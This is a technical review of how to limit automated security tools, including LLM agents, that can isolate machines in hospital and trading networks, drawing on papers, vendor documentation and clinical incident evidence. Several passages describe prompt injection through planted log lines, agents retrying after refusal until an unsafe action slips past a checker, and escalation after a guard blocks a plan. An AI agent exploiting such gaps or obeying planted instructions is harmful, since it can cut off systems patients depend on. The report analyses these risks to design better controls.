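Checkers that estimate safety are also less reliable when the agent can retry after a refusal. If a checker wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, Wan and colleagues calculate that an agent proposing ten unsafe actions has a 40% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With fifty proposals, the chance is 92%. This can happen without bad intent, since planning software normally retries. They propose that the checker first work out the whole set of permitted actions and control the risk that the set contains anything unsafe. A fixed calculation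 such as 3 − 1 gives the same answer however often the agent asks, so the remaining risk is that the figure of three is wrong.

### Why office networks fit this approach poorly

All these methods need a model of the system so the checker can predict what an action will do. Hsain and Almuhammadi assume a finite number of states, a predictable result for every action, and full knowledge of the current state. In a hospital's IT network, staff add machines and programs change their connections without anyone updating a model. The security software is also still trying to find out which machines the attacker controls, which is the most important part of the state.

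Runtime assurance also needs a safe state that the system can always reach. An aircraft's backup controller might hold it in level flight. A security tool usually falls back to doing nothing and alerting somebody, which lets the attack continue. Disconnecting everything would stop the attacker but also disrupt the hospital's operations. *Towards Safe World Models* argues more generally that stopping safely is an objective in itself, and that suppressing the current action does not achieve it.

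*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a design for approving changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems. It adapts the approach but makes a weaker claim. Its gate enforces the approval procedure, but judging whether a change is right remains probabilistic.

A hospital could still build a shield for a small part of its network, such as three imaging terminals. Staff can probably list everything the terminals depend on, and they can prepare a fallback that blocks all of a terminal's traffic except to the archive, login server and DNS server. This slows an attacker without stopping the scans, but it leaves open a path to the archive.

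### Simulating an action first

A copy of the network could supply the missing model. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system that would test each containment action on such a copy before carrying it out, to check for cascading failures such as the loss of the only active DNS server. Every action would come with a script to reverse it, and the system could take only reversible actions on its own.

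The researchers tested a different part of the system on recorded sign-ins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include labelled activity by people playing the attacker. On eight days of unseen data, the software found 87% of the attack events with a precision of 0.91, meaning about one in eleven of its detections was wrong. It took a median of 6.33 seconds to show an analyst a recommendation with an explanation.

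The paper's summary describes the 6.33 seconds as a full cycle that includes human approval, but the breakdown contains no approval step and no simulation. The results also include no test of whether the copy predicts failures correctly or whether the reversal scripts work, so the simulation, the scripts and the limit to reversible actions are proposals for now.

The component the researchers trained does not choose containment actions either. It can only gather information, in one of four ways, or give a final verdict. The paper is inconsistent about which actions then need human approval. One passage requires a person to approve every change to the infrastructure, while another lets reversible measures, such as quarantining a mailbox, run automatically after a second AI component has checked the reasoning. Both passages require approval for disconnecting a computer, which the researchers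 class as irreversible. That is stricter than Microsoft's automatic isolation of workstations, and it seems sensible for a server whose missed records nobody can restore.

The checker would need the invariant even with an accurate copy. Belter and Głąbowski observe that a simulation can predict what an action will do but cannot determine whether to allow it. For example, the simulation might predict that one terminal will remain, but the checker needs the clinicians' minimum of two to determine that this is too few.

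### What a proof about a policy covers

Formal policy verification checks whether a set of rules satisfies a stated property. A program translates both into logic and searches for a request that the rules allow and the property forbids. If it proves that no such request exists, the property holds for every possible request, including ones no tester would have tried. The hospital could use this method to prove that its rules never let the security software isolate a machine whose `supportsCare` tag is true or missing. The proof would still hold if somebody had wrongly set the tag to false on the computer that prints patients' wristbands, but the rules might then let the software isolate that computer.

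A proof about single requests cannot cover the race between the two agents. To cover it, the hospital needs a model of the agents and every order in which their steps can occur. Such models grow quickly as agents are added, and a proof for three agents does not automatically hold for four. For *S-Bus*, a program exhaustively checked a three-agent model with 20,763,484 states, but the developers used a reduced version for four agents.

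The property can also leave out much of what people care about. Hsain and Almuhammadi certified that the defender could always keep to the safety rule in each of their five network configurations. They then let learned attackers and defenders play against each other within those limits. Two layouts had almost identical structural scores, but on average 22.7% of machines were clean in one and 80.7% in the other. The hospital could likewise prove that two imaging terminals always remain, but both could be on the wrong floor. A proof can't establish that the property is the right one, so clinicians have to judge that.

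### When a language model writes the rules

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, which a language model could translate into code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested this by translating 372 access rules into Rego. A translation counted as correct if it compiled, met a style checker's standards and passed two kinds of test. A single prompt produced correct code for 15.3% of the rules. A longer process, which first extracted the parts of each rule and then checked the code in several stages, reached 50.3%.

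Much of that gap comes from rules for which the single prompt produced no code. It produced code for only 77 rules, and on those it scored 74.0%, compared with 90.9% for the longer process. Errors in code that compiled were more dangerous, because they are harder to notice than a missing rule. The single prompt handled only three of eight prohibitions correctly, while the longer process handled seven. In the faulty cases, the model often wrote only a default refusal, which a later permission can override. The single prompt also dropped the condition from four of nine rules that depended on a status such as "pending".

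These scores may still be too generous, because the longer process generates its tests from the same extracted parts as its rules. If the model misreads a sentence, the rule and the test can be wrong in the same way. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the tests from the rules, and they say that passing their tests does not show that a rule means what its author intended.

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, had a language model fill in a fixed form, which ordinary software then turned into rules. They tested this on 714 sentences from public requirements documents and found that the rules matched the meaning of 95.7% of them, with 31 errors. Results with minor problems, such as a slightly too general name, still counted as matches, and only 77.0% of the results had no problem at all. The researchers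 marked the results themselves, with help from a language model but without seeing which system had produced each one.

In 18 of the 31 errors, the output omitted a permission or duty and recorded only that one item belonged to another. In seven it gave a duty the wrong trigger, and in four it dropped a condition. Dropping the condition from "the software may isolate an imaging terminal while two others are working", for example, would permit the software to isolate all three.

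Structural checks, which examine a policy's form, rarely find such errors. When researchers deliberately made 120 correct rules too broad, structural checks from an earlier system caught only 11. Habib and colleagues instead turn each rule back into English and ask a language model whether the original sentence states it. Their check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person for review and found 26 of the 31 errors. At those rates, a 200-sentence policy would start with about nine errors, and the check would miss one or two.

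The researchers also loaded the rules into an enforcement engine from NIST, which returned the expected result for all 390 test requests. They had worked out those results from the translated rules, so the test, like the proofs about Cedar, covers only the engine. The engine also could not evaluate conditions, so the standard version of the policy always granted 98 of its 715 permissions that the text allowed only under certain conditions. A stricter version withheld those permissions and left the conditions for another program to check. Unless the hospital wrote that program, its rule about the terminals would either always permit isolation or never permit it.

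Neither study tested containment policies, and both started from fairly concrete sentences. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's process kept a rule only if it could clearly identify who acts, what they do and what they act on, and it rejected 166 of the 372. It would probably also reject "do not endanger patients". The measured error rates are more relevant to a sentence such as "the software must not isolate an imaging terminal unless two others are working". The hospital can write that sentence only after its staff have chosen the service, the measurement and the threshold.

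## Where the limits are enforced

The hospital's rule about imaging terminals is easiest to put in the prompt, the text that instructs a language model. An operator could write "do not isolate an imaging terminal unless two others are working" and then give the model access to the isolation command. The model would probably follow the instruction most of the time. But a prompt only influences which action the model chooses, so the command would still work if the model used it against the rule.

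An attacker can also influence the model's choice, because the model reads data from machines the attacker controls. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) note in *PocketAgents* that an attacker could plant instructions in a log line or steer the model with a misleading process name, a technique known as prompt injection. They therefore treat the model as an untrusted component. It can request an action, but a separate program checks the request, and only that program can reach the software that changes the network.

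This separation depends on who holds the credential, the key or token that the security product requires before it accepts a command. If the model holds it, the model can skip the checker it is supposed to consult first. A misled model can at worst send a bad request when only the checker holds the credential.

### One request, from proposal to log

Suppose an agent finds a suspicious program on imaging terminal 2.

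1. The agent sends a structured request that names the action, the terminal and the alert behind it. It holds no credential for the EDR product.
2. The enforcement point looks up the terminal's role and the number of working terminals in its own sources, applies the rules, and reserves a place in the count.
3. If the rules permit the action, the enforcement point uses its credential to send the isolation command.
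4. It logs the request, the facts it used, the version of the rules, the decision and the result, including refusals.

The third step can take days. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, if a computer is offline when somebody submits an isolation command, Defender keeps retrying for up to three days. A command that passed the check on Friday could disconnect the terminal on Monday, after another terminal has failed. The hospital's reservation therefore has to stay in place until the command succeeds or the retries end.

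Barbieri and colleagues built a version of this sequence. Each of their agents consists of three data files: a manifest that lists the permitted actions and the required fields of a report, a prompt, and a file of local facts such as machine roles. The checking program accepts a report only if its fields have the right form and the manifest lists the requested action. The running system does not yet check that the target appeared in the data the agent read. The researchers applied that check to the records afterwards.

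The 18 trials ran on a small simulated company network, where the only disruptive action was blocking a network address and port. In 13 trials the agent made a valid request, and the block stopped the attack at the first machine, between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In four trials the checker rejected the model's answer as malformed. In the remaining trial the model submitted a valid report that did not confirm malware, so no block followed. The attacks in these five trials ran to completion, with seven machines infected and four files stolen.

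The four rejections show that a strict check can discard analysis the model has done. In three of them, the model wrote its analysis in ordinary prose and never produced a report. In the fourth, it wrote eight reports along the way but did not include one in its final answer. The checker ignored the earlier reports, which seems right because the model's conclusions might have changed since then.

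No model in these trials requested an action outside its manifest, so the refusal of such a request, the safeguard that matters most to a hospital, was never tested. Every trial included an attack, so the results don't measure how often the agents would block legitimate traffic. Until the check on targets runs before the action, a misled agent could still get a permitted block applied to the wrong address.

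### Stricter guards and fixed catalogues

*CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026), a design for defending the software in cars, checks more conditions. Before each step of a response, its guard applies fixed rules to test whether the agent's objective is on an allowed list, the type of action fits that objective, every input came from an authenticated source, and the action writes only to trusted destinations. A separate language model then judges whether the action serves the objective. An action must pass both checks, so the model can't permit anything the fixed rules block.

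That is a sensible way to use an unreliable judge. Petrovic and colleagues argue that an attacker who misleads the other agents still faces a judge they have not influenced. However, the judge reads a description of the action and its context, which may include the attacker's text.

The way the system handles a refusal is more worrying for a hospital. It plans again and raises the severity of its response by at least one level, on a scale of soft, moderate and hard. If the guard blocks a proposal to throttle a terminal's connection, the system might next propose isolating the terminal. The guard checks each new plan, so its rules have to cover the most drastic action available as well as the usual ones. Petrovic and colleagues say their system never commits an unsafe action without approval, but their experiments measured how well it finds 47 planted flaws in car software and did not test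 the guard.

Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security testing, reports in a press release, *Horizon3 Announces Breakthrough Research Making Autonomous AI Cyber Defense Safe to Deploy* (2026), that its commercial system never proposed an action outside an approved catalogue in more than 420 deployments. The underlying paper, *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026), describes an architecture in which the model selects from finite catalogues that the surrounding tools enforce. The company's chief executive is one of the paper's eight authors. When a catalogue is enforced this way, working software should produce a count of zero, and that count is no evidence that the permitted actions are harmless.

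The catalogue also concerns a different kind of action, because the system adjusts the settings of EDR products and doesn't isolate machines. The paper reports that a version using the model Claude Sonnet 4 cut the attacker's expected payoff by 59% compared with a simpler automated method. The press release adds that every policy change improved the defence, with "no risk of regression". Both claims are about how well the attacker does, so a setting that blocks a hospital's scheduling program along with ransomware could still score well.

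*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, by two of the same researchers (Prinos and Brush, 2026), gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It notes that Microsoft recommends running each new setting in audit mode for 30 days, to see how many legitimate programs it would have blocked, before turning blocking on.

### Every route has to pass the check

An enforcement point can control only the requests that reach it. The hospital can claim that software never violates the policy by cutting off its image archive only if every use of a command, credential or service that could cut it off is checked first. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation. For containment, the hospital has to apply the principle to the effect, not just to one command, because several commands can have the same effect.

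The hospital's rules forbid isolating the archive, but the archive might run as a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Microsoft warns that isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, its software for hosting virtual machines, blocks the network traffic of every virtual machine on it. A request to isolate the physical server could therefore pass the check, because its target isn't the archive, and still take the archive offline. The enforcement point has to treat it as a request to isolate everything the server hosts.

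A second tool creates another gap. Several products can send an isolation command to Defender from outside:

- Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes an automation that does this when Defender detects a severe infection.
- The identity company Ping Identity offers a similar command in Ping Identity's *Microsoft Defender Connector*, which sends requests through Defender's programming interface.
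- Red Canary's *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* includes both full isolation and a selective kind, which becomes full isolation if the customer has not written any exceptions.

If the hospital connects one of these products directly to Defender, the product's commands bypass the hospital's own check. The product might have good limits, but those limits don't include the reservation on the imaging terminals. Tools can also undo each other's actions. Microsoft warns that a script that keeps every active employee's account enabled could reactivate an account Defender has just disabled during an attack.

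A broad credential has the same effect even when there is only one tool. Suppose the agent needs to read alerts, and an engineer gives it a key that also permits isolation. The agent then has two routes to the same machine, and only one includes the check. The engineer should issue a read-only key instead. By default, part of Defender acts as LocalSystem when it disables accounts in an organisation's own directory. LocalSystem is the most powerful built-in account on the servers that run the directory. An operator can assign an account with fewer permissions, and the directory itself could then refuse some requests.

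Limits are hardest to enforce on a service that the vendor runs. Prinos and Brush describe how leading EDR products have moved from rules that customers configure to autonomous components that work alongside those rules or replace them. In their early laboratory trials, Defender contained accounts and isolated machines without instruction from the agent they were testing. They found that customers typically control such components through coarse switches and can't inspect how the components reach decisions. A hospital can write careful Cedar rules for its own agent, but it can't place them between the vendor's decision and the vendor's software on the hospital's computers.

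### What Defender can do without asking

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption, which isolated the machine at QNET, is such a service. It can take any of these actions:

| Action | What it blocks | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate device | Almost all of a computer's network traffic | Workstations that run Defender |
| Contain device | Traffic between a device and the computers that run Defender | Devices with or without Defender |
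| Contain address | Traffic to and from a network address | Devices that Defender does not manage |
| Contain critical asset | Selected ports and directions of traffic | Servers in certain roles |
| Disable user | Use of an account | Accounts in Microsoft's directories; Okta and AWS in preview |
| Contain user | An account's access to computers that run Defender | Suspicious accounts |

Isolation is the newest action in Microsoft's attack disruption. Microsoft's June 2026 overview of the feature still labelled isolation a preview. In August, Microsoft presented it as a working part of the product but did not announce general availability. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an independent analysis from trackr.live, reports that isolation is on by default for customers who meet the requirements.

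The workstation limit applies only to isolation, the first row of the table. According to trackr.live, servers can still be contained. Isolation works through Defender's software on the affected computer, whereas containment works through the other computers, which stop communicating with the suspect device. If Defender contains the image archive, every terminal that runs Defender will stop exchanging data with it.

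Containment also applies to equipment that cannot run Defender, such as many medical devices and industrial controllers. These devices could still communicate with each other, but they would lose contact with the computers that run Defender, which may include the ones staff use to supervise them.

The limit doesn't apply to accounts either. Defender could still stop all three terminals by disabling the account that fetches scans. If an organisation synchronises its own directory with Microsoft's cloud directory, Defender disables the account in both. Containing the user instead leaves the account active in the directory and blocks its use only on protected computers, but a service that runs on those computers may still stop.

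*Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), a post on Microsoft's product blog, explains that fully isolating critical servers could disrupt business operations. Microsoft Defender instead identifies the server's role and blocks only the functions an attacker is using. For example, it might stop a directory server from opening remote connections to other machines while still letting it answer sign-in requests.

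This is close to what a hospital would want for its archive, but Microsoft's examples are DNS servers, domain controllers (which handle sign-in) and DHCP servers (which assign network addresses). These roles are much the same in every organisation, so a vendor can work out in advance which traffic they need. An image archive or a plant's data server has local dependencies that the vendor doesn't know, so marking the archive as critical may not produce a suitable set of blocks.

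### The settings an operator controls

Customers can exempt accounts, device groups and network addresses from attack disruption, although Microsoft advises against it. Each type has its own list, so exempting the imaging terminals as a device group does not exempt the account they use to fetch scans. To protect the service, a customer has to find and exempt every account, device and address the service relies on.

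For device groups, the exemption is one of five automation levels, which run from full automation to no automated response. The three in between are labeled "semi", and Microsoft's pages differ on what these levels do. Microsoft says in its guide to exclusions that the strictest of the three requires approval for all remediation actions. But in its configuration guide, as it stood in June 2026, it states that the semi level lets attack disruption start without manual approval.

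The approvals probably apply to cleaning up files, since the level names refer to folders, while attack disruption follows a separate path. According to the configuration guide, Defender could isolate a hospital's imaging terminal without approval even if the hospital had chosen "require approval for all folders" and reasonably expected that to cover isolation. Only "no automated response" excludes the device group from automated containment, and that setting also turns off automatic investigation and repair for those devices. Until Microsoft reconciles the two pages, the hospital should assume that a semi level provides no protection against isolation.

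Microsoft notes that attack disruption can act on a device even when Defender's antivirus is in passive mode, which organisations use when they run another antivirus product. To turn off attack disruption entirely, a customer has to open a support case. Turning it off stops the automatic actions but not the alerts.

None of these settings can express the hospital's rule that at least two terminals must keep working. The documented exclusions have no field for a time of day, a count or the current state of a service. Defender treats the three imaging terminals as workstations and may isolate all three if it classifies them all as controlled by an attacker.

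Operators have one finer control, selective isolation. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* explains how administrators can write rules that let chosen programs or addresses keep communicating while a device is isolated. Once such rules exist, automatic isolation follows them by default, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by trackr.live. The hospital could use these rules to build its restricted fallback for an infected imaging terminal.

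Those rules apply to every device under selective isolation, and any condition left blank counts as "any". A rule that gives only the archive's address would therefore let any program, including the attacker's, reach the archive from every selectively isolated workstation in the hospital. On Windows, the hospital can limit the exception to the image viewer by adding that program's file path. Defender then ignores the rule on machines that don't have the viewer. The exception doesn't cover other programs that the viewer starts, so staff need to check that the viewer still works under isolation before they rely on the rule.

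### Confirmation in other products

Darktrace, whose software watches network traffic for unusual behaviour, supports more of the conditions that an action envelope needs. Customers can restrict its automatic responses to certain times, devices or events. They can also run the software in Human Confirmation mode, where a person approves each response. Darktrace says many customers start in this mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks. Its milder actions include blocking one type of connection and limiting a device to its normal pattern of traffic.

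The company sells its platform for both OT and office networks, but describes confirmation as a general mode, not as a rule for OT. A plant that wants a person to approve every action on its control network has to configure that itself and keep the setting when the office network moves to full autonomy.

Check Point's automation for isolating Defender devices can also either act automatically or wait for an administrator. Check Point's *Isolate endpoint device* extends the action to computers protected by CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, two other EDR products. A shared limit could be set there, since one approval step could cover several products.

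But a confirmation setting governs only the product that has it. Darktrace can also isolate a device through Defender or CrowdStrike, and in confirmation mode it would do so only after a person approved. Defender's own attack disruption would act without that approval, even on the same computer. To cover more tools, the hospital can withdraw permission to isolate machines or disable accounts from everything except its enforcement point, and connect products such as Darktrace and Check Point through it. Defender's built-in attack disruption will still operate outside the enforcement point, so for each critical system the hospital has to either exempt it from attack disruption or accept that Microsoft's software may cut it off.

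## Isolation in hospitals

To decide which systems to exempt from automatic isolation, a hospital needs to know what care would stop if software cut each one off, and what staff could do until it was reconnected.

### What stops and what staff can fall back on

An isolated imaging workstation still runs, but it can't fetch scans from the archive. A doctor in the emergency department can walk to another terminal, but a surgeon in the middle of an operation often can't. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed Reddit posts and 59 studies of cyberattacks on healthcare. One of the risks they list is that a spinal surgeon who can't open a scan will operate at the wrong level of the spine.

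A medication-dispensing server typically passes prescriptions to locked drug cabinets on the wards. If the server goes offline, new prescriptions may not reach the cabinets. Whether nurses can still open the cabinets depends on the product, so the hospital has to test this with the server disconnected.

*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* measures a fallback for prescribing at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. The hospital shut down its information system for about 90 minutes and gave staff emergency programs for looking up records and placing orders. Staff placed 22 orders, ten of them for medication, and each took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete. That delay is tolerable for most drugs, but the hospital had scheduled the shutdown for two in the morning and warned its departments beforehand, whereas automatic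 isolation gives no warning.

The laboratory interface carries test requests from the hospital's records to the laboratory and sends results back. The analysers still run without it. *Management of post-analytical processes in the clinical laboratory according to ISO 15189:2012* describes a fallback in which doctors request tests on paper, and laboratory staff set up each test by hand and send back printed results. Once the link is restored, the staff enter the results into the system and check that no request is missing. The main danger is a mix-up between patients. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* warns that manual copying causes more errors while the electronic checks that would catch them are off. Paper is also slow. In one post that Straw and colleagues collected, a member of staff reported a four-hour delay for troponin, a blood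 test used to diagnose heart attacks.

Without the login service, staff who aren't already signed in can't open any of these systems. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019) report in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* that an intensive care unit in London had planned for losing access to its records. If only the records server failed, any computer on the network could show an offline copy of the charts. If the whole network failed, staff would print the charts from designated backup computers. During an eight-hour outage the unit switched to paper and care continued, but patchy network loss made it harder to tell whether the network or the server had failed. Isolating some computers and not others could cause the same confusion.

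The backup computers need protection too. Each one is normally a spare PC with a printer, so an inventory tool might label it an office workstation, and the hospital's allow list lets software isolate office workstations. Staff also have to be able to unlock them without the login service, or the computers will be unusable when needed.

Many clinicians have no such plan to follow. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* describes table-top exercises in which clinicians recalled chaotic switches to paper at night, with little leadership and no defined protocol.

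### The same computer, idle or in use

The Merge Hemo system monitors patients during cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors guide a thin tube through a blood vessel to examine the heart. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Hemo Programmable diagnostic computer* (2014) lists the system's two parts as a patient data module and a monitor PC.

*Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure* (Alder, 2016) reports that a computer screen went black during the procedure at a US hospital on 8 February 2016. Staff waited about five minutes for the application to restart while the patient was sedated, then completed the procedure successfully. According to the report to the FDA, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation*, antivirus software was scanning the PC every hour. The scan blocked access to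 the data the application was recording, and the application crashed.

Softpedia's *Medical equipment crashes during heart procedure because of antivirus scan* explains that the manufacturer, Merge Healthcare, investigated the crash and filed the report, although press accounts often attribute the investigation to the FDA. Merge blamed the hospital for ignoring its instructions, which say to scan only vulnerable files and skip medical images and patient data. The company had an interest in blaming the hospital, but the mechanism is plausible. Merge also warned customers that year of a similar problem with its eye-imaging systems, in which an antivirus scan could permanently delete a newly captured image. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017) lists 1,627 sites that may have had the affected versions.

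An hourly scan presumably ran on the catheterisation PC many times without harm when the room was empty. The PC's asset class was the same each time, and the scan was dangerous only when a patient was present. The time windows in Kang and colleagues' scheme wouldn't capture this difference either, because they follow the IT department's calendar of maintenance and change freezes, and a patient can be on the table during any window.

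Network isolation would have affected this PC differently from a scan. Softpedia reports that the patient module connects to the PC through a serial cable, which would keep working during isolation. The readings might therefore stay on the PC's screen but disappear from any computer that receives them over the network. The hospital can test this by isolating the PC when the room is empty.

### Three rules for three catheterisation rooms

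Suppose a hospital has three catheterisation rooms, each with one monitoring computer. It could limit isolation in any of these ways:

- **By asset:** the software must never isolate a computer that the inventory lists as a catheterisation monitor.
- **By clinical state:** the software may isolate a monitor only if its room has reported within the last minute that no procedure is in progress.
- **By remaining capacity:** the software may isolate a monitor only if at least two rooms could still start a procedure afterwards.

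A rule that bars the security tool from isolating specific devices protects every patient in surgery, but it also stops the tool from isolating a monitor that an attacker takes over at midnight, when the operating room is empty.

The rule based on clinical state lets the software act at midnight. Isolating a healthy monitor in an empty room causes some inconvenience, but isolating it during a procedure could seriously injure a patient, so the same alert can justify isolation at one hour and not at another. However, the rule would also let the software isolate all three monitors at 3 a.m., shortly before an ambulance arrives with a heart attack patient.

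The rule based on remaining capacity prevents that, but it doesn't account for whether a room is in use. When all three rooms are working, it allows the tool to isolate one where a procedure is under way, even though staff can't easily move the patient halfway through. The hospital therefore needs both the condition on clinical state and the condition on capacity.

The rules need different data:

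| Rule | Data needed | Do hospitals usually have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The clinical role of each computer | Partly: an inventory may list the PC without its role |
| Clinical state | A live signal that a procedure has started or ended | Seldom in a form that security software can read |
| Remaining capacity | Working tests of each room, a map of what the rooms share, and a minimum set by clinicians | Some of the parts, seldom the whole |

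The last column is a judgement because there is little direct evidence. A procedure schedule is the easiest substitute for a live signal, but procedures overrun and emergencies never appear on it. The monitoring application would be a better source because it receives readings only when a patient is connected.

Live information can be unreliable even in a heart intensive care unit. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) describes a unit whose central monitoring system lost its server connection at about 11 a.m. and again at about 1 p.m. Staff noticed only at 4 p.m., when they tried to review the recordings, because the system had no alert for a lost connection. Jabin found no confirmed harm to patients, and no security software was involved. In such a unit, a rule that treats an absence of readings as an empty room would permit isolation while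 patients were still connected. The software should require a positive signal that the room is empty, and assume a procedure is in progress when it receives no readings.

The minimum for remaining capacity also depends on how close other hospitals are. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that rural hospitals under ransomware attack were four to seven times further from the nearest unaffected hospital than urban ones were. If a rural hospital has only one catheterisation room, a minimum of one room would always forbid isolating it, just as the rule by asset does.

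### Evidence of harm when hospitals lose systems

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to Falcon, its EDR software, and computers that installed it crashed. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning US hospitals' internet-facing systems for signs of ransomware. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. They classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, reading patient records and monitoring unborn babies. They judged another 631 irrelevant to care or could not identify their purpose.

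These are counts of services that became unreachable from outside. They cover only hospitals that use Epic's record software, and they don't show whether staff had a workaround or whether any patient was harmed. Most services recovered within six hours, though 7.8% were out for more than 48. Technicians had to repair each crashed computer by hand. An isolated computer is usually easier to restore, because staff can release it remotely. A faulty detection rule could still spread as widely as CrowdStrike's update did, so each hospital needs its own cap on the number of isolations.

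Studies of ransomware come closer to measuring harm to patients. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week. The death rate among patients already in hospital when the attack began rose by 34–38% in relative terms. Straw and colleagues report the study's estimate as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

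The comparison behind these estimates is fairly strong. For hospital volume, Neprash and colleagues compared attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later (described in the study's appendix), so both groups were likely targets and differed mainly in timing.

Evidence on whether attacks harm patients at neighbouring hospitals is mixed. An earlier draft of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals and found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to nearby hospitals. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals next to one under attack, in which survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. Both findings can be right, since a delay of minutes matters far more in a cardiac arrest than for the average patient. The second study also covers only one attack,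 so its percentages probably rest on few patients.

Attacks vary a lot in severity. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak reduced total admissions at infected hospitals in England's National Health Service by about 6% a day, according to Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*.

No AI decided to isolate a system in any of these cases. In the catheterisation room, an antivirus program ran on a timer. CrowdStrike distributed code with a programming error. In the ransomware cases, criminals encrypted files, and people sometimes disconnected systems in response.

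To contain an attack in May 2021, Ireland's health service decided to switch off all health IT systems and disconnect the national health network from the internet, O'Grady recounts in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*. This effectively isolated health services across the country, and staff immediately lost access to patient records, clinical and laboratory systems, email and networked phones.

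The ransomware figures therefore combine harm from the attackers with harm from the response. They are good evidence that patients suffer when a hospital loses most of its systems, whatever the cause. That supports quickly isolating one infected computer if doing so prevents a wider loss, and strictly limiting how many systems security software may disconnect. The figures can't be scaled down to estimate the harm from isolating a single workstation.

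### Leaving an infected device connected

*Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs detected 142 malware infections affecting 207 medical devices in its medical centres between 2009 and 2011, including some in radiology, radiation oncology and laboratories. The figures are old, and they don't show how many infections spread because a device stayed online.

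If an infection does spread, staff may need their fallbacks for much longer than they planned. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average hospital downtime after a successful attack at more than 24 days. The fallbacks in the examples above lasted 90 minutes and eight hours. Straw and colleagues describe cancer doctors reconstructing chemotherapy doses from memory, and a cancer service where infusion visits initially fell by 63%.

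Suppose an infected catheterisation monitor stays connected for an hour-long procedure, and this adds a 1% chance (an invented figure) of a three-week outage across the hospital. The expected loss is about five hours of hospital-wide outage (1% of 504 hours), far more than losing one room's work for an hour. Even a small chance of spread can therefore outweigh the disruption from isolating one machine, but the patient being treated faces the danger from isolation immediately. A sensible policy would use a restricted fallback like the one for the imaging terminals, alert somebody in the room, and isolate the computer fully when the procedure ends. The hospital would have to work out in advance which traffic the procedure needs.

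Official guidance helps with parts of this decision. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* counts eighteen FDA safety alerts about vulnerabilities, including five on implants, three on external devices such as infusion pumps and two on patient monitors. An alert can identify a risky model in advance, but only the hospital can know whether a particular device is treating a patient at a given moment. For laboratories, the ISO 15189 standard requires a contingency plan for technical failures that names who is responsible for each action. A hospital could use this plan to record who may disconnect the laboratory interface.

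ReliaQuest, which sells an AI security platform, recommends that the software isolate a compromised billing workstation immediately, but only investigate a clinically critical system and leave the containment decision to a person. It warns that disabling one shared account could lock clinicians out of medication dispensing at twelve sites. But it also recommends that when activity is certainly malicious, the software contain it immediately and without approval, and says one customer applies this "regardless of asset type". Under that customer's rule, the software could disconnect a catheterisation monitor during a procedure if the monitor had contacted a known attacker's server.

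ReliaQuest says this customer, a behavioural health provider, now contains threats in about 12 minutes on average, compared with 2 hours 47 minutes for the sector. It doesn't give a source for the sector average or say how often containment interrupted care. A behavioural health provider is also unlikely to have many catheterisation rooms, so its results are weak evidence about the hardest cases in an acute hospital.

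## Isolation in trading systems

When security software isolates a trading firm's computer, the orders that computer has already sent stay on the exchange's computers until somebody trades against them or cancels them. Each trade obliges the firm to deliver money or securities, usually within a day or two, so the firm can take on new obligations while the computer is isolated.

### What continues after each component goes offline

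In a typical firm, a trading program decides what to buy and sell, and a risk engine checks each order against limits. An order gateway then passes the order to an exchange and receives reports of completed trades. A market-data feed supplies prices, and a settlement link carries the instructions for payment and delivery. Isolating each component has a different effect while orders are live:

| Isolated component | What stops | What continues |
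|---|---|---|
| Order gateway | New orders, cancellations and trade reports through that gateway | Orders already open at the exchange |
| Risk engine | All new orders, if the gateway waits for approval | Open orders, plus unchecked new ones if the gateway does not wait |
| Market-data feed | Current prices | Programs that trade or check limits using the last price they received |
| Settlement link | Instructions to pay and deliver | Trading, which creates more payments to make |

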